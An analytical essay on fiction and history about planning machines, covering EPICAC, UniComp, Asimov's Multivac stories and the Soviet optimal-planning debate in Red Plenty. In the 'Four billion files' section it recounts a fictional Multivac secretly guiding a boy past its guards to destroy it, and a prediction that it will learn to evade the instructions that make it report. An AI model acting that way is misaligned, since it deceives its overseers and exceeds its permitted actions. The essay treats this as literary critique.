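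Each condition added to the Phools' instruction would rule out only one bad outcome, and the Phools would have to think of that outcome in advance. If they had required that every citizen stay alive, the machine could have put them all to sleep in rows. If they had also required that citizens stay awake, it could have drugged them. A human official given the same instruction would fill in the missing conditions without noticing, because officials already understand that it is meant to benefit the citizens.

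Testing the machine in one village first would be safer than relying on a list, since anyone could see that it had turned the villagers into discs. But the test only helps if the Phools can take the power back afterwards. In Lem's story nobody does, and the Phools can't object once they have become discs.

The Polish censors passed the 1954 book as a satire of capitalist society. The mass unemployment fits that description, but giving all power to one authority that promises harmony sounds at least as much like Poland's own government at the time.

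### A cost that nobody measures

Underhill's daughter, Gay, gives up the violin although nobody has forbidden it. Her humanoid teacher plays so well that she sees no point in practising, and she would have stopped even if the humanoids had lifted every ban in the house.

Vonnegut built his first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), around losses like hers, drawing partly on his time at General Electric. During a third world war, American engineers and managers learn to run factories with hardly any workers, and they carry on in peacetime. A computer called EPICAC XIV, installed in Carlsbad Caverns, decides how many refrigerators, door knobs and everything else the country should make. It also decides how many engineers and managers the country needs, and what test scores qualify people for those jobs. (Vonnegut had used the name EPICAC in a short story in 1950. It echoes ENIAC, an early electronic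 computer, and ipecac, a drug that makes people vomit.)

EPICAC is good at this. Ordinary families have houses, appliances and enough to eat. But anyone whose work a machine can do more cheaply has to join either the army or the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, which does odd jobs such as mending roads. In one scene a visiting ruler, the Shah of Bratpuhr, tours a typical home, where the wife is washing clothes by hand because her washing machine has broken down. She says she doesn't mind, because it gives her something to do.

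A planner like EPICAC would treat the woman's household as lacking a working washing machine, fix the machine, and count the repair as an improvement. The humanoids took Aurora's stove deliberately, because it conflicted with their goal, but this woman's laundry doesn't conflict with any goal of EPICAC's. Her empty afternoons are a side effect of a plan about something else, and none of the figures EPICAC uses include them.

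EPICAC's masters would find it hard to add a sense of purpose to its objective function. They could make it provide more jobs, but the Corps already provides jobs, and its members despise them because they know the country could manage without their work. A planner can supply as many refrigerators as people like, but it can't make people needed while it replaces them with machines. It would have to reserve some work for them and accept lower output, which means deciding how much output to give up so that people have useful work.

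There is still a case for EPICAC. Much of the work that machines replaced was dull or dangerous, and people can find purpose outside paid work. Vonnegut's displaced workers mostly don't, and he blames this partly on a society that still judges people by their jobs. If he is right, a computer that sets production targets can't repair that part of the damage.

The rebels in Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, the Ghost Shirt Society, try to get rid of the machines by force, and the novel offers no better remedy. Crowds in the city of Ilium smash everything mechanical, useful or not, but the revolt fails elsewhere. In the ruins of Ilium, a group of people gathers round a broken soft-drink machine and starts repairing it with great enjoyment. The repair gives them back the useful work that automation took from them, but it also begins to rebuild the automated system.

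### A goal that belongs to someone else

In Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970), a computer called UniComp, or Uni, manages the human race. It assigns people their jobs and homes, decides whether they may marry or have children, and approves what they take from the stores. Monthly drug treatments keep everyone docile and content. People believe that Uni governs them impartially, with no human in charge.

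The hero, Chip, gets off the drugs and eventually leads a group into the computer's underground site to blow it up. There he finds that a small colony of programmers controls Uni. They live beside the machine in luxury under Wei, one of the founders of the world state, whom everyone believes to be long dead. They treat breaking in as an entrance exam, and rebels clever enough to reach them are invited to join.

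Uni carries out its programmers' wishes accurately, so by their standard it has no alignment problem. Until this point, a reader could take it for another machine like the humanoids' Central, with a kind goal and no sense of proportion. But giving Uni kinder instructions would achieve nothing while Wei could change them back.

Levin prepares for this early in the book. When Chip is a child, his grandfather, who helped to build Uni, takes him past the attractive display that visitors see, which is only a model, and shows him the real memory banks deeper underground. Even on this tour, Chip doesn't learn who writes the programs, since he could hardly tell that from looking at the hardware.

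Sledge locked everyone out of Central, including himself, so nobody could correct his mistake. UniComp has the opposite weakness, because a few people can correct it and nobody else can correct them. A lock like Sledge's would have kept Wei out. A designer who tried to learn from only one of these stories would probably build the machine in the other. Both stories have received the Libertarian Futurist Society's Hall of Fame award, Levin's in 1992 and Williamson's in 2018.

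Chip pretends to join the programmers, then destroys the computer. This frees people from Wei, but it also removes their only system for distributing food and medicine, and the novel ends before anyone has to replace it. Exposing the programmers and letting the public choose new ones would have been less drastic, but it would have had to wait until the drugs wore off, since a population on full treatment would very likely have chosen Wei.

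## Multivac and the information a planner needs

The humanoids and UniComp never seem short of facts, but Multivac, the giant government computer in Asimov's stories, often has trouble getting them. It depends on people to tell it what they want, what they intend to do and what they have produced. Asimov wrote more than a dozen Multivac stories from 1955 on, naming the computer after UNIVAC, an early American machine. The stories don't form a consistent history, since Multivac is half a mile long in one and fills Washington, D.C. in another. Asimov mostly assumes that Multivac means well, without relying on the Three Laws to guarantee it.

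### One voter

In "Franchise" (1955), which Asimov reprinted in *Robot Dreams*, the United States holds its 2008 elections by questioning one man. Norman Muller, a department store clerk in Bloomington, Indiana, learns from a secret service agent that Multivac has picked him as the year's Voter. On Election Day, technicians in a hospital room read him Multivac's questions for nearly three hours. Afterwards he remembers only one, "What do you think of the price of eggs?" Instruments record his blood pressure, heartbeat, skin conductivity and brain waves so that Multivac can judge how strongly he feels about each answer. The computer takes about an hour to combine his answers with the trillions of facts it already has. The result decides thousands of contests, from the presidency down to a council seat in Wilkesboro, North Carolina.

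Muller's father-in-law, Matthew, who is old enough to have voted, explains that people grew impatient with waiting all night for the count. They built machines that compared the first few votes with votes from the same places in earlier years and projected the total. (UNIVAC had done this on television in 1952.) Bigger machines needed fewer votes, and Multivac needs only one.

Statistically, the last step is very different from the earlier ones. If a pollster asks n people at random, and a share p of the population supports a candidate, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at one half and n at 1,000, that is about three percentage points, and the size of the country hardly matters. With n at 1, the formula gives 98 points. It isn't meant for samples that small, but the candidate's support could indeed be almost anything.

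Suppose that either Smith or Jones has 52 percent of the vote, and you have no idea which. If you ask 1,000 random voters and 520 choose Smith, the chance that Smith is ahead rises from 50 percent to about 96 percent. If you ask only one random voter and that voter chooses Smith, the chance rises to 52 percent.

Multivac chose Muller as the most representative voter. It could identify him only because it had a great deal of information about everybody else. Paulson, the technician in charge, says that Multivac "already has most of the information it needs" and is only checking some attitudes that it can't work out on its own.

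One person could be enough if everyone's attitudes moved together. Suppose the files predict that the president will get 51 percent if people are no more annoyed about prices than usual, and one point less for each extra unit of annoyance. If Muller's answers and pulse reveal two extra units, the president loses with 49 percent. Everything except Muller's level of annoyance comes from the files, including the rule for inferring the whole country's annoyance from his.

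This method is fragile because anything peculiar to Muller affects the prediction for every voter, whereas one person's bad mood would barely change a poll of 1,000 people. Muller has slept for about an hour and is terrified of the responsibility. If the two units of annoyance come from his bad night, the wrong candidate wins. The agents seem to know this, since they take away the family's newspapers, disconnect the television and spend days trying to get him into a normal state of mind.

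### What the files can't supply

An election collects information about what people want, and Multivac might do this better than a ballot. It includes people who would not have voted, and it measures how much people care, whereas a ballot counts mild and passionate preferences equally.

But an election is also how people give a government permission to rule, and predicting that they would give it is not the same as getting it. A doctor who is sure a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her. Multivac asks only Muller, who can't refuse to take part, and as far as the story reveals, it never asks him which candidate he prefers. There are no ballots, so nobody can demand a recount. Paulson won't tell Muller who won, and Muller has to sign a promise never to reveal the questions or his answers.

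Matthew objects to a machine telling him how he would have voted just because "some joker in Milwaukee" opposes higher tariffs. He might want to vote "cockeyed just for the pleasure of it", or not vote at all. Multivac could perhaps predict even that, but he would still have lost the chance to prove the prediction wrong, and with that chance his small share of control over the government.

The system also leaves no one to hold responsible, since the voters can't blame themselves for a bad president or vote Multivac out. Muller's wife, Sarah, tells him that the choice is Multivac's responsibility and everyone knows it. Muller answers that people still curse the "MacComber vote" of 1988, as though Humphrey MacComber, a truck farmer who never asked to be picked, had put a bad president into office by himself.

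Nothing in "Franchise" suggests that Multivac gets the answer wrong, so any fault lies with the people who found voting tedious and let a machine do it. Most of them don't miss voting. Sarah tells her daughter that what Grandpa did "wasn't really voting", and Muller goes home proud that the citizens have exercised their "free, untrammeled franchise" through him.

### Four billion files

The Multivac of Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958) also directs the Earth's economy, and it doesn't have to infer people's attitudes from a single voter. It keeps a file on each of four billion people. At eighteen, everyone goes through a ceremony and fills in forms about their "innermost thoughts" and "most secret deeds", which they then update every year. An official warns them not to lie, since a false answer won't fit the pattern made by the others. (The Machines reject bad data on the same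 principle.)

Harold Quimby, who works at Multivac's Baltimore station, sees all this as a trade in which people have given up their privacy for prosperity, peace and safety. Because those benefits are abstract, he thinks each person also needs a personal reward. That reward is advice: anyone may go into a booth, type in a problem and get the best available answer within minutes. Multivac adds each question to the questioner's file, so people give up a little more privacy each time they ask, and the story mentions no way to decline the trade.

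Every day, Multivac projects each file one day forward and lists the crimes people are likely to commit. Corrections officers watch the suspects, and murder has almost disappeared. Bernard Gulliman, the politician in charge, hopes to be the first to finish a term without a murder. He also plans to have Multivac predict disease.

One morning the list includes a far worse crime, with a probability of 12.3 percent. Two of Gulliman's officials, Ali Othman and Rafe Leemy, leave it off his copy because they expect him to panic and interfere. Multivac has named Joseph Manners, a mild man in Baltimore who insists he is planning nothing. The officials put him under observation and then house arrest, and the probability rises to 17.3 percent. When they arrest him, it rises to 22.4 percent.

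Othman realises that children have no files of their own, so Manners's file also covers his sixteen-year-old son, Ben, who has slipped out to ask Multivac how to help his father. Multivac has sent him to Washington with directions for getting past the guards and pulling a lever that would burn out many of its own circuits. It picked the family because Ben looks like a page who works there. Officers catch him in time. Othman then asks Multivac what it wants more than anything else, a question nobody has asked before. It answers, "I want to die."

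Hayek had complained that statisticians lump different things together, and in this story a single entry combining two people misleads the officials, even though they have four billion files. The officials make their task harder by refusing to tell the Manners family what the crime is. Manners's wife points out that the family could explain if they knew, and someone might then have mentioned Ben.

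The system has another weakness that nobody in the story notices. When officers act on a prediction of murder and no murder follows, they can't tell whether they prevented one or the suspect never intended one. At a probability of 15 percent, 85 out of 100 suspects would not have killed anyone even if the officers had done nothing. Multivac could therefore build up a nearly perfect reputation whether or not its individual accusations were sound, and the officials had no reason to doubt a misleading one.

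Othman blames human dependence. He says people have loaded their troubles onto Multivac for fifty years, and that it has come alive and grown tired. He admits he has only just thought of this, but Multivac's answer supports him. Multivac had collected everyone's secret thoughts, but nobody had ever asked for its own. The officials discovered the plan only because Multivac's instructions forced it to report the danger to itself and to record its advice to Ben. Othman expects Multivac to learn to get round those instructions and eventually succeed.

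### Doctored figures

In "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), Multivac has no secret wishes, but the people around it don't trust it. Earth has just defeated the Denebians after a ten-year war. While crowds cheer the computer that directed the fighting, three men sitting in its empty corridors confess their distrust to one another.

John Henderson, the chief programmer who fed data to Multivac, says that the figures on production, resources and trained manpower became meaningless in the second half of the war, because civilian and military leaders hid bad results and exaggerated good ones to protect themselves. (Soviet factory managers did much the same to their planners.) Henderson began by changing figures that were obviously impossible, and ended by writing whatever seemed necessary. Max Jablonsky, who interpreted the results, assumed that they were worthless. His best technicians had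 left for other war work and he didn't trust the replacement parts, so he altered the output by intuition. Lamar Swift, the head of the government, suspected that he couldn't rely on the reports he received, so he made his hardest decisions by tossing a coin.

The defences against bad information that Asimov gave his earlier machines would have failed here. Calvin's Machines could compensate for a disobedient steel director because they received accurate figures for how much steel he had made. Multivac gets such figures from people with a reason to falsify them. Checking the data for consistency wouldn't necessarily help either, because Henderson had a smaller computer, the Multivac Annex, prepare false data to a pattern he had designed.

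The men's adjustments could also have made things worse, because neither man could allow for the other's. If a factory builds 100 ships and reports 120, Henderson might guess correctly and enter 100. Jablonsky, who thinks the results are unreliable but doesn't know what Henderson has done, might then cut the figure again.

Freedman (2024), in *Dystopian Visions*, has some sympathy with Henderson and Jablonsky. Freedman, who writes about computing in schools, designs spreadsheets that leave room for the user's judgement, because a person sometimes needs to apply common sense. That is reasonable if other people can see the adjustment and argue with it. Henderson and Jablonsky kept their adjustments secret, so nobody could find out whether their intuition was any better than the original figures.

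Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov's The Machine That Won the War* (2021) blames human arrogance, and the leaders who padded their reports do deserve blame. But Henderson had a better reason for his silence. The war effort and public morale both depended on faith in Multivac, and he thought that if he admitted the truth, Swift would have to dismiss him and refuse to believe it. People's dependence on the machine made it dangerous to tell them that it wasn't working. In "The Last Question" (1956), by contrast, Multivac and its successors reply for trillions of years that they lack the data to say how to reverse the running down of the universe. The last of them finds the answer only after the stars have gone out.

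Earth's victory is weak evidence that tossing a coin is a good way to make decisions. Someone who tosses a coin for twenty yes-or-no decisions gets them all right about once in a million attempts, so most of Swift's hard decisions probably didn't matter much, or the Denebians made worse ones. A coin does have two small advantages over Multivac, since officials can't feed it false data and the enemy can't predict it. If Henderson is right about morale, Multivac may have helped to win the war simply because people believed in it.

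### After the shutdown

Asimov's *The Life and Times of Multivac* appeared in the *New York Times Magazine* in January 1975, and *Creative Computing* reprinted it the following year. Catastrophes have left only five million people on Earth. Multivac grew out of the computers that saved them, and it now keeps them in perfect comfort with the help of millions of robots. It also decides who may have children and what work people may do. When Simon Hines attacks one of its outlets, Multivac takes away his work permits for two years.

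Ronald Bakst, a designer of mathematical games, testifies against Hines. As a result, he loses his companion, Noreen, and his remaining friends in the Congress, a self-appointed group of fourteen dissidents. Noreen admits that Multivac saved humanity but says that its help "will soften us to death". She argues that people could direct the robots, farms, mines and factories themselves. When Bakst asks how well they could do it, she says they would manage well enough and improve with practice.

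Multivac lets people say whatever they like and punishes only what they do. Bakst has worked out that a network like Multivac's must have at least one point where a break would bring down everything else, and he does nothing disloyal for years so that Multivac will trust him enough to let him near that point. The Multivac of the 1958 story, which made people write down their secret thoughts, would have had a better chance of catching him, because this one judges his loyalty by his behaviour, which he can control.

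Bakst also needs to distract Multivac, so he asks for help with a problem about combinations of genes and suggests using the solution to breed a more contented humanity. Multivac's highest priority is human happiness, and it judges that accepting Multivac would make people happiest. It devotes so much effort to the problem that it has little left for running the world. The breeding would have prevented the kind of discontent with the plan that the humanoids removed by surgery.

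Bakst walks up to the vital point, pulls a joint apart, and Multivac goes quiet for good. He tells the fourteen members of the Congress, who are watching as projected images, that he has given them their freedom. They stare at him in silence, and the story ends with him asking, "Isn't that what you want?"

In a preface, Asimov says he set the story centuries ahead so that the problem of man versus machine would be "stark and simple", but the ending is less simple. He doesn't explain why Bakst's listeners are silent. They may be shocked, or afraid of having to run the farms and mines without practice, or they may have discovered that they enjoyed demanding freedom more than they wanted it. Noreen could still be right that people will learn, and the robots are still working when the story stops. But nobody asked the rest of the five million, and Bakst says Multivac can't be rebuilt, so they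 can't reverse his decision if they would rather have kept the machine.

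## Red Plenty and prices set by computer

In the early 1960s, a group of Soviet economists and mathematicians tried to persuade their government to let computers set prices for the whole economy. Francis Spufford's *Red Plenty* (2010) follows the idea from a Leningrad tram in 1938 to its defeat some thirty years later. Like Heinlein's accumulator, the computers in the book are calculating machines with no will of their own, so any failure must come from the arithmetic, the data or the people.

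*Red Plenty* is an odd mixture of fiction and history. Spufford says on the book's website that it "tells a true story, but it tells it as a story". It has eighteen chapters and thirteen main characters, some of them real people, according to Danny Reviews. Short historical essays in italics come between the stories. In long notes at the back, Spufford separates what is true from what he altered, guessed or made up (Frug 2012).

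Most of *Red Plenty* takes place under Nikita Khrushchev, who promised that Soviet citizens would soon live better than Americans. His promise seemed less absurd then than it does now. The economy was growing fast, although The New Inquiry's *Footnote Fairy Tale* attributes this to how poor the country had been, and adds that further growth was using up more and more resources. The state also owned nearly all industry, so in theory it could direct everything towards what people needed.

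In practice, planners at Gosplan, the state planning committee, did their calculations by hand. According to Chris Said's *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016), they often tracked only the 10,000 most important products out of hundreds of thousands. When they raised the target for one product, they usually raised the targets of its direct suppliers but not those of the suppliers' suppliers. Factories then stood idle because they lacked parts.

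### The plywood problem

Leonid Kantorovich was a 26-year-old mathematics professor in Leningrad when the laboratory of the Plywood Trust asked him for help. The Trust had eight peeling machines and five kinds of wood, and each machine handled some kinds faster than others. It wanted as much peeled wood as possible, in fixed proportions. In *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, the English version of his 1939 report, Kantorovich (1960) estimates that the standard method would have required about a billion trials. He found a shortcut, which in *Red Plenty* comes to him on a tram while he is also working out how to get some shoes.

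As a smaller example, suppose a workshop makes a product from one each of parts A and B. In an hour, machine 1 can make 10 of A or 20 of B, and machine 2 can make 30 of A or 40 of B. Either machine can divide its hour between the two parts.

The obvious plan is for each machine to make equal numbers of parts A and B. Machine 1 spends two thirds of its hour on A and makes 6.7 pairs. Machine 2 spends four sevenths of its hour on A and makes 17.1 pairs, for a total of 23.8.

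Machine 2 is faster at making both parts, but the best division of work depends on how much of one part each machine gives up to make the other. Machine 1 gives up two Bs for each A it makes, while machine 2 gives up only one and a third. Machine 1 should therefore make only B, producing 20. If machine 2 spends 6/7 of its time on A and the rest on B, it makes 25.7 As and 5.7 Bs. Together, the same machines now make 25.7 pairs, 8 percent more than before.

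This is a problem in linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. Kantorovich's shortcut was to look for a number for each part, which he called a "resolving multiplier" and economists now call a shadow price. Let a complete pair be worth 1, so that the prices of A and B add up to 1. In the best plan machine 2 makes both parts, so an hour spent on either must be worth the same, and 30 times the price of A must equal 40 times the price of B. That makes A worth 4/7 and B worth 3/7. At those prices, an hour's work earns:

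| | Making A | Making B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10 × 4/7 = 5.7 | 20 × 3/7 = 8.6 |
| Machine 2 | 30 × 4/7 = 17.1 | 40 × 3/7 = 17.1 |

A manager who wants to earn as much as possible will put machine 1 on B without being ordered to. Machine 2 earns the same either way, so its manager has no reason to resist the right split, but can't work out that split from the prices without also knowing that the workshop needs equal numbers. (A two-machine example in Gardner's *L. V. Kantorovich* (1990) has the same feature.) In a country with thousands of factories, only those on the borderline between two products would need this extra guidance.

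The prices also prove that no better plan exists. Whatever the machines make in the hour, machine 1's output can't be worth more than 8.6 and machine 2's can't be worth more than 17.1. Since a pair is worth 1, together they can't make more than 25.7 pairs. The same figures show that six more minutes of machine 1 would add about 0.86 of a pair and six more minutes of machine 2 about 1.7, which is useful to know if only one of them can have a repair crew.

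Mises had argued that things like machine time could get meaningful prices only if people bought and sold them. Here the prices come from four output figures and a goal, without any trading. Gardner points out the irony that while Lange and Hayek were arguing about socialist prices, a Russian unknown to them was proving that such prices exist. The proof holds only if making more of something never makes it cheaper per unit. Steel mills and airlines don't meet that condition because they have large fixed costs.

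The gains varied, and for the Plywood Trust the best plan beat the simple one by only 4.8 percent. The fast machines were fast at nearly everything, so there was little to gain from specialising. Kantorovich replied to sceptics that the improvement cost almost nothing, and that even a tenth of a percent would be an enormous sum across the whole economy.

He also took the goal as given, which in the workshop was equal numbers. For a whole country, as Shalizi notes in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), somebody has to decide how many towels are worth giving up for how many diapers, and so on for millions of products. Linear programming finds the best way to reach a goal even if the goal is badly chosen, so it doesn't solve the alignment problem.

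### Managers who lie

Kantorovich wrote to Gosplan suggesting that it reform its prices, and Gosplan replied that no reform was necessary. He gave up economics in 1943 because it had become dangerous. Gardner repeats a story about a Leningrad railway-carriage factory that used his methods to halve its scrap metal. Nearby steelworks relied on the scrap, and the Party summoned Kantorovich on suspicion of sabotage. The military, which wanted him for its atomic programme, got him out of trouble.

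His ideas became more respectable after Stalin's death, and he helped to found a laboratory for mathematical economics at Novosibirsk, in Siberia. In the novel, a younger economist, Emil Shaidullin, argues for these ideas. He and his allies want a computer to calculate shadow prices and managers to do the rest, so that the economy can run "without anyone needing to possess impossibly complete information". They oppose the cyberneticist Viktor Glushkov's proposal that a computer give every factory its orders.

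Spufford doesn't share his characters' confidence. In *Response*, a reply to his critics, Spufford (2012) says that calculating the prices would take the same impossibly complete information that Gosplan had been failing to collect for decades. The workshop example supports his point, because whoever calculates the prices needs the speeds of both machines, while each manager needs only the prices and the speeds of one.

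Kantorovich had considered this objection in 1939. He answered that any properly run factory needs such figures anyway to set wages and order materials, and that errors in rough figures should average out. If you choose the larger of two eggs, it may turn out to be rotten, but if you choose the 500 largest from a box of 1,000, you will almost certainly do well overall. This argument works for harvest forecasts, which may be too high or too low, but it fails for Soviet factory managers, who often had a reason to err in the same direction, understating their capacity to get an easier target.

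Suppose the manager of machine 2 reports half its real speeds, 15 of A or 20 of B an hour. A computer using these figures will plan for 16.7 pairs and assign machine 2 15 of A, which it can make in half an hour. Paying managers out of profits wouldn't necessarily stop the lying, because the false report raises the price of A from 4/7 to 2/3, so machine 2 now earns 20 instead of 17.1 from a full hour of making A. Shalizi thinks planners could live with random errors, but says there is no good mathematical way of dealing with lies.

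In *Red Plenty*, the Gosplan official Maksim Mokhov argues with Shaidullin in 1965 about setting prices by computer. Mokhov complains that if targets come straight from the computer, people will lose the power to correct errors. Shaidullin thinks that with optimal prices there won't be any errors. Mokhov replies that the prices are "only as good as the data they're based on." He has spent nearly thirty years failing to get truthful data out of managers, and he doesn't expect a new form to change them. Current Affairs' *The Quest for Red Plenty* treats the scene as a key reason for doubting the scheme.

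Mokhov is right that Shaidullin has left out correction. But Gosplan's officials corrected their plans using reports from the same managers, and another episode in the novel shows how that could go wrong.

In Red Plenty, a factory that makes viscose for sweater yarn and tyre cord receives a target that its machine can't meet. Complaining would look like defiance, and missing the target would end the managers' careers. They hear that the manufacturer has designed a better machine, so they wreck their own and report an accident, hoping to get the new model. The planners believe them but allot them another of the old model. Soviet prices for such equipment are based on weight, and the new model is lighter, so the manufacturer would get less credit for building it.

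Each of these people has responded sensibly to the plan, but the country has lost a working machine for nothing. Gosplan's files now record an accident, so it doesn't learn that the target was too high. Basing prices on weight can do similar damage in the workshop. If A and B have the same price because they weigh the same, both machines earn more by making B. The workshop ends the hour with 60 of B and no A, so it has no complete pairs.

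Chekuskin, a fixer, makes his living from such failures. He arranges swaps between factories that lack what they need to meet their targets, and collects favours and payments from all sides. He calls himself a "servant of the Plan", and there is some truth in this, since the plan would fail more often without him. He is the Soviet version of Hayek's shipper, because his knowledge of who has a spare pump and might release it is the sort that never enters into statistics. But while a shipper can advertise his rates, Chekuskin has to work through friendship and bribery, so supplies go to the people with the best connections. A policeman who knows that Chekuskin is too well connected to arrest beats him up instead and leaves him in the snow.

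### Prices that may not move

In June 1962, the Soviet government raised the prices of meat and butter. This made some economic sense, since shops were selling meat for less than it cost to produce, but nobody was using Kantorovich's equations to set shop prices. In the southern city of Novocherkassk, where a locomotive works had also just cut its workers' pay, strikers marched to the Party's headquarters. Soldiers fired on the crowd and killed more than twenty people. Spufford tells the story through a junior Party official who has to watch the shooting.

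Shaidullin's scheme depends on prices that rise when something is scarce. After Novocherkassk, the leaders know what a price rise can lead to and don't want to risk another. Alexei Kosygin, who became premier when Khrushchev fell in 1964, brought in reforms that gave more weight to profit, but officials went on fixing the prices. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* calls the government's use of the economists' ideas "piecemeal and toothless". This partial use may have been worse than toothless. The workshop produced 23.8 pairs when each machine followed a crude order to balance its output, but none when managers chased profit at the wrong prices.

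The refusal also closed off a possible way around the lying. Suppose the planners know nothing about the machines and start with equal prices. They see plenty of B and no A, so they raise the price of A until somebody starts making it, which happens at about 4/7. They have found the right price without asking a manager anything. Kantorovich's method of calculation works much like this on paper, by raising the multiplier of whichever part is running short, and Lange had proposed doing it with real prices in the 1930s. A large factory could still hold back its output to push a price up, but the method relies on what comes out of the factory, which is harder to fake than a form. It also requires the public to accept changing prices, which is hard for a government to ask when it has recently shot people in a protest over the price of meat.

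### Fact and invention

Kantorovich, Khrushchev, Kosygin and Glushkov were real people, and the killings really happened. Shaidullin's career resembles that of Abel Aganbegyan, an economist at Novosibirsk who later advised Mikhail Gorbachev. In his reply to critics, Spufford pairs another character, Zoya Vaynshteyn, with the real geneticist Raissa Berg. Chekuskin, Mokhov and the managers of the viscose factory are invented.

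The invented episodes have real counterparts. Said describes steelworks that made too many thick tubes and never enough thin ones because their targets were set in tons. Factory managers routinely lied about their factories' capacity so that they would get more resources. According to Said, central planners preferred the CIA's analyses of certain Soviet commodities to the reports of local Party bosses.

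The largest guess in the book is about Kantorovich's motives. Spufford, who worked only from sources in English, says he had to choose "more or less in the dark" and made Kantorovich a true believer. As evidence, he cites Kantorovich's innocence in academic disputes and the four decades he spent offering his services through every change in Soviet politics.

Shalizi, however, noticed a flaw in Kantorovich's published argument that his prices agreed with the theory that value comes from labour, which Soviet economists had to respect. The argument works equally well for any other input, so it would show just as convincingly that value comes from water or electricity. A mathematician of his ability must have seen this, which suggests that he meant the argument as cover. Spufford welcomed the point, and mentioned that he had left out Kantorovich's long friendship with an economist of the pre-revolutionary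 school. Kantorovich may have both believed in planning and disguised his mathematics to protect it. Boldyrev and Düppe, in *Programming the USSR*, call him a "partisan technocrat".

Spufford takes a darker view of the people the scientists had to persuade. He argues that once the revolutionary generations had gone, the system promoted those who were "best at getting along in a tyranny" over those devoted to its aims. The well-meaning people in *Red Plenty* are therefore mostly those who can calculate a plan but have no power to carry it out.

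### What the critics blame

Readers disagree about what the story proves. In a post on *Red Plenty*, Holbo (2012) says he began the book thinking it was an alternative history in which the planners succeed, and kept waiting for that to happen. A commenter thought the mistake was natural because the novel makes the failure look like bad luck, as if the reform might have worked if Khrushchev had better manners and people had stayed calmer at Novocherkassk.

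The economist John Quiggin, in a comment on Farrell's *Red Plenty Coda* (2012), lists four problems that could have made the planning scheme fail. The leaders may have followed their own political agendas. Factories and households may not have supplied the right data. The computation may have been too big, as Shalizi argues. Lumping products together to simplify the problem may inevitably ruin the answer. Quiggin expects that several of these problems would each have been enough, and thinks the data problem is probably the hardest.

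In *Is Red Plenty possible?*, a review in a British socialist magazine, Taaffe (2010) blames Stalinist rule. Taaffe argues that Spufford set out to discredit planning and inadvertently showed how much it could achieve under workers' democratic control. The reviewer in *Current Affairs*, also a socialist, tests the idea by imagining a Soviet Union with free elections and a free press but the same economic system. Such a country would probably not have exported Ukrainian wheat in the 1930s while Ukrainians starved, but the reviewer doubts that grocery shopping in the 1980s would have been much less frustrating. Mokhov's problem, at least, would remain, because workers who elect their manager have as much reason as anyone to want an easy production target.

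Slate Star Codex regrets that the planners "never got the chance", and Spufford agrees that the Soviet case reveals little about optimal planning, since the government never applied more than a fragment of it. Even those fragments ran into both bad information and politics. Said describes an attempt to divide 60,000 customers' orders for 10,000 steel products among 500 producers. Such projects brought modest gains, but one researcher complained of spending 90 percent of his time cleaning up the data. In the cement industry, officials kept plants open that should have closed according to the calculations.

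Spufford also sees a difficulty for Mises and Hayek. Their argument against planning itself should apply to both early and later industrialisation, but Soviet planning coped with the early stage and broke down only later, as the number of products grew. Mises could answer that the early stage was just as wasteful, and that a country can grow quickly while wasting a great deal.

Spufford's last doubt applies even if the calculation is perfect. The economists hoped to free people from markets that nobody controls. But if a factory closes because of prices set by a computer, its workers may feel as powerless as if a stock exchange had caused the closure, even if they voted for the plan's goal. They could vote to change the goal, though Shalizi doubts that citizens could understand a plan for millions of products well enough to know what to change.

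## How much computing a whole-economy plan takes

Even with honest managers and an agreed goal, planners would still have to compute the plan. In *Red Plenty*, Shaidullin admires a paper that uses this point to refute Glushkov's scheme for running every factory by computer. The paper models the Soviet economy as a system of equations with fifty million variables and five million constraints, and calculates that the best machine of the day would need about a hundred million years to solve it. Shaidullin concludes that his own scheme, in which the computer only sets prices, is the only remaining option.

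Faster hardware would have made that calculation feasible. P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms* puts the BESM-6, the workhorse of Soviet computing in 1969, at 800,000 operations a second, and the American supercomputer Titan, a record-holder of the early 2010s, at 17.6 quadrillion. If the paper's estimate was for a machine like the BESM-6, and Titan could divide the work evenly among its processors, Titan would finish the calculation in less than two days. But in 2012 the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that a realistic plan has far more variables than this, and that the computing required grows much faster than the number of variables.

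### A thousand years for one plan

A variable is a quantity the planner has to choose, such as how many brown shoes of one size to make. A constraint is a limit, such as the amount of leather available. For a linear program with n variables, m constraints and a permitted error of ε, the best guarantee Shalizi could offer was a number of steps proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, n, the computing time grows like n^3.5, so a problem twice the size takes about eleven times as long.

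The economist Alec Nove wrote that the Soviet Union of 1983 had 12 million distinct products, down to particular types of ball bearing. A good commercial program of 2012 could handle that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumes it would take one second. At that speed, Gosplan could have compared dozens of plans in a morning.

A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With a thousand places, 12 million products would require 12 billion variables. Having 1,000 times as many variables multiplies the computing time by 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, so a calculation that took one second would take roughly a thousand years. Goods that spoil, or that people need only in winter, would also require separate variables for different dates.

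Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because the permitted error enters the formula only through its logarithm. Allowing an error of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million would cut the thousand years to five hundred. Splitting the economy into a thousand independent regions would save much more. Each region would have 12 million variables and take a second to plan, for a total of 17 minutes. But regions trade with each other, and all industries compete for the same workers. A planner who ignored these connections would get something like the uncoordinated firms that socialists wanted to replace.

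A computer 30 billion times faster would also be enough. At the steady doubling in speed known as Moore's law, that would take about half a century. If the number of variables grows by a factor of a million rather than a thousand, the wait is just over a century. Shalizi wrote that he would eagerly read a novel by Iain Banks or Ken MacLeod in which planning becomes feasible in the early 22nd century. A commenter replied that MacLeod had already written one, though with a later date.

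Shaidullin's scheme doesn't avoid the problem, because no known method finds the best prices with less computing than the best plan. In the workshop with two machines, the right prices were enough to show that nobody could make more than 25.7 pairs. So a fast way to find prices would also be a fast way to calculate how much an economy can produce. Shalizi allows that a shortcut might exist, but says anyone who recommends the scheme has to find it first.

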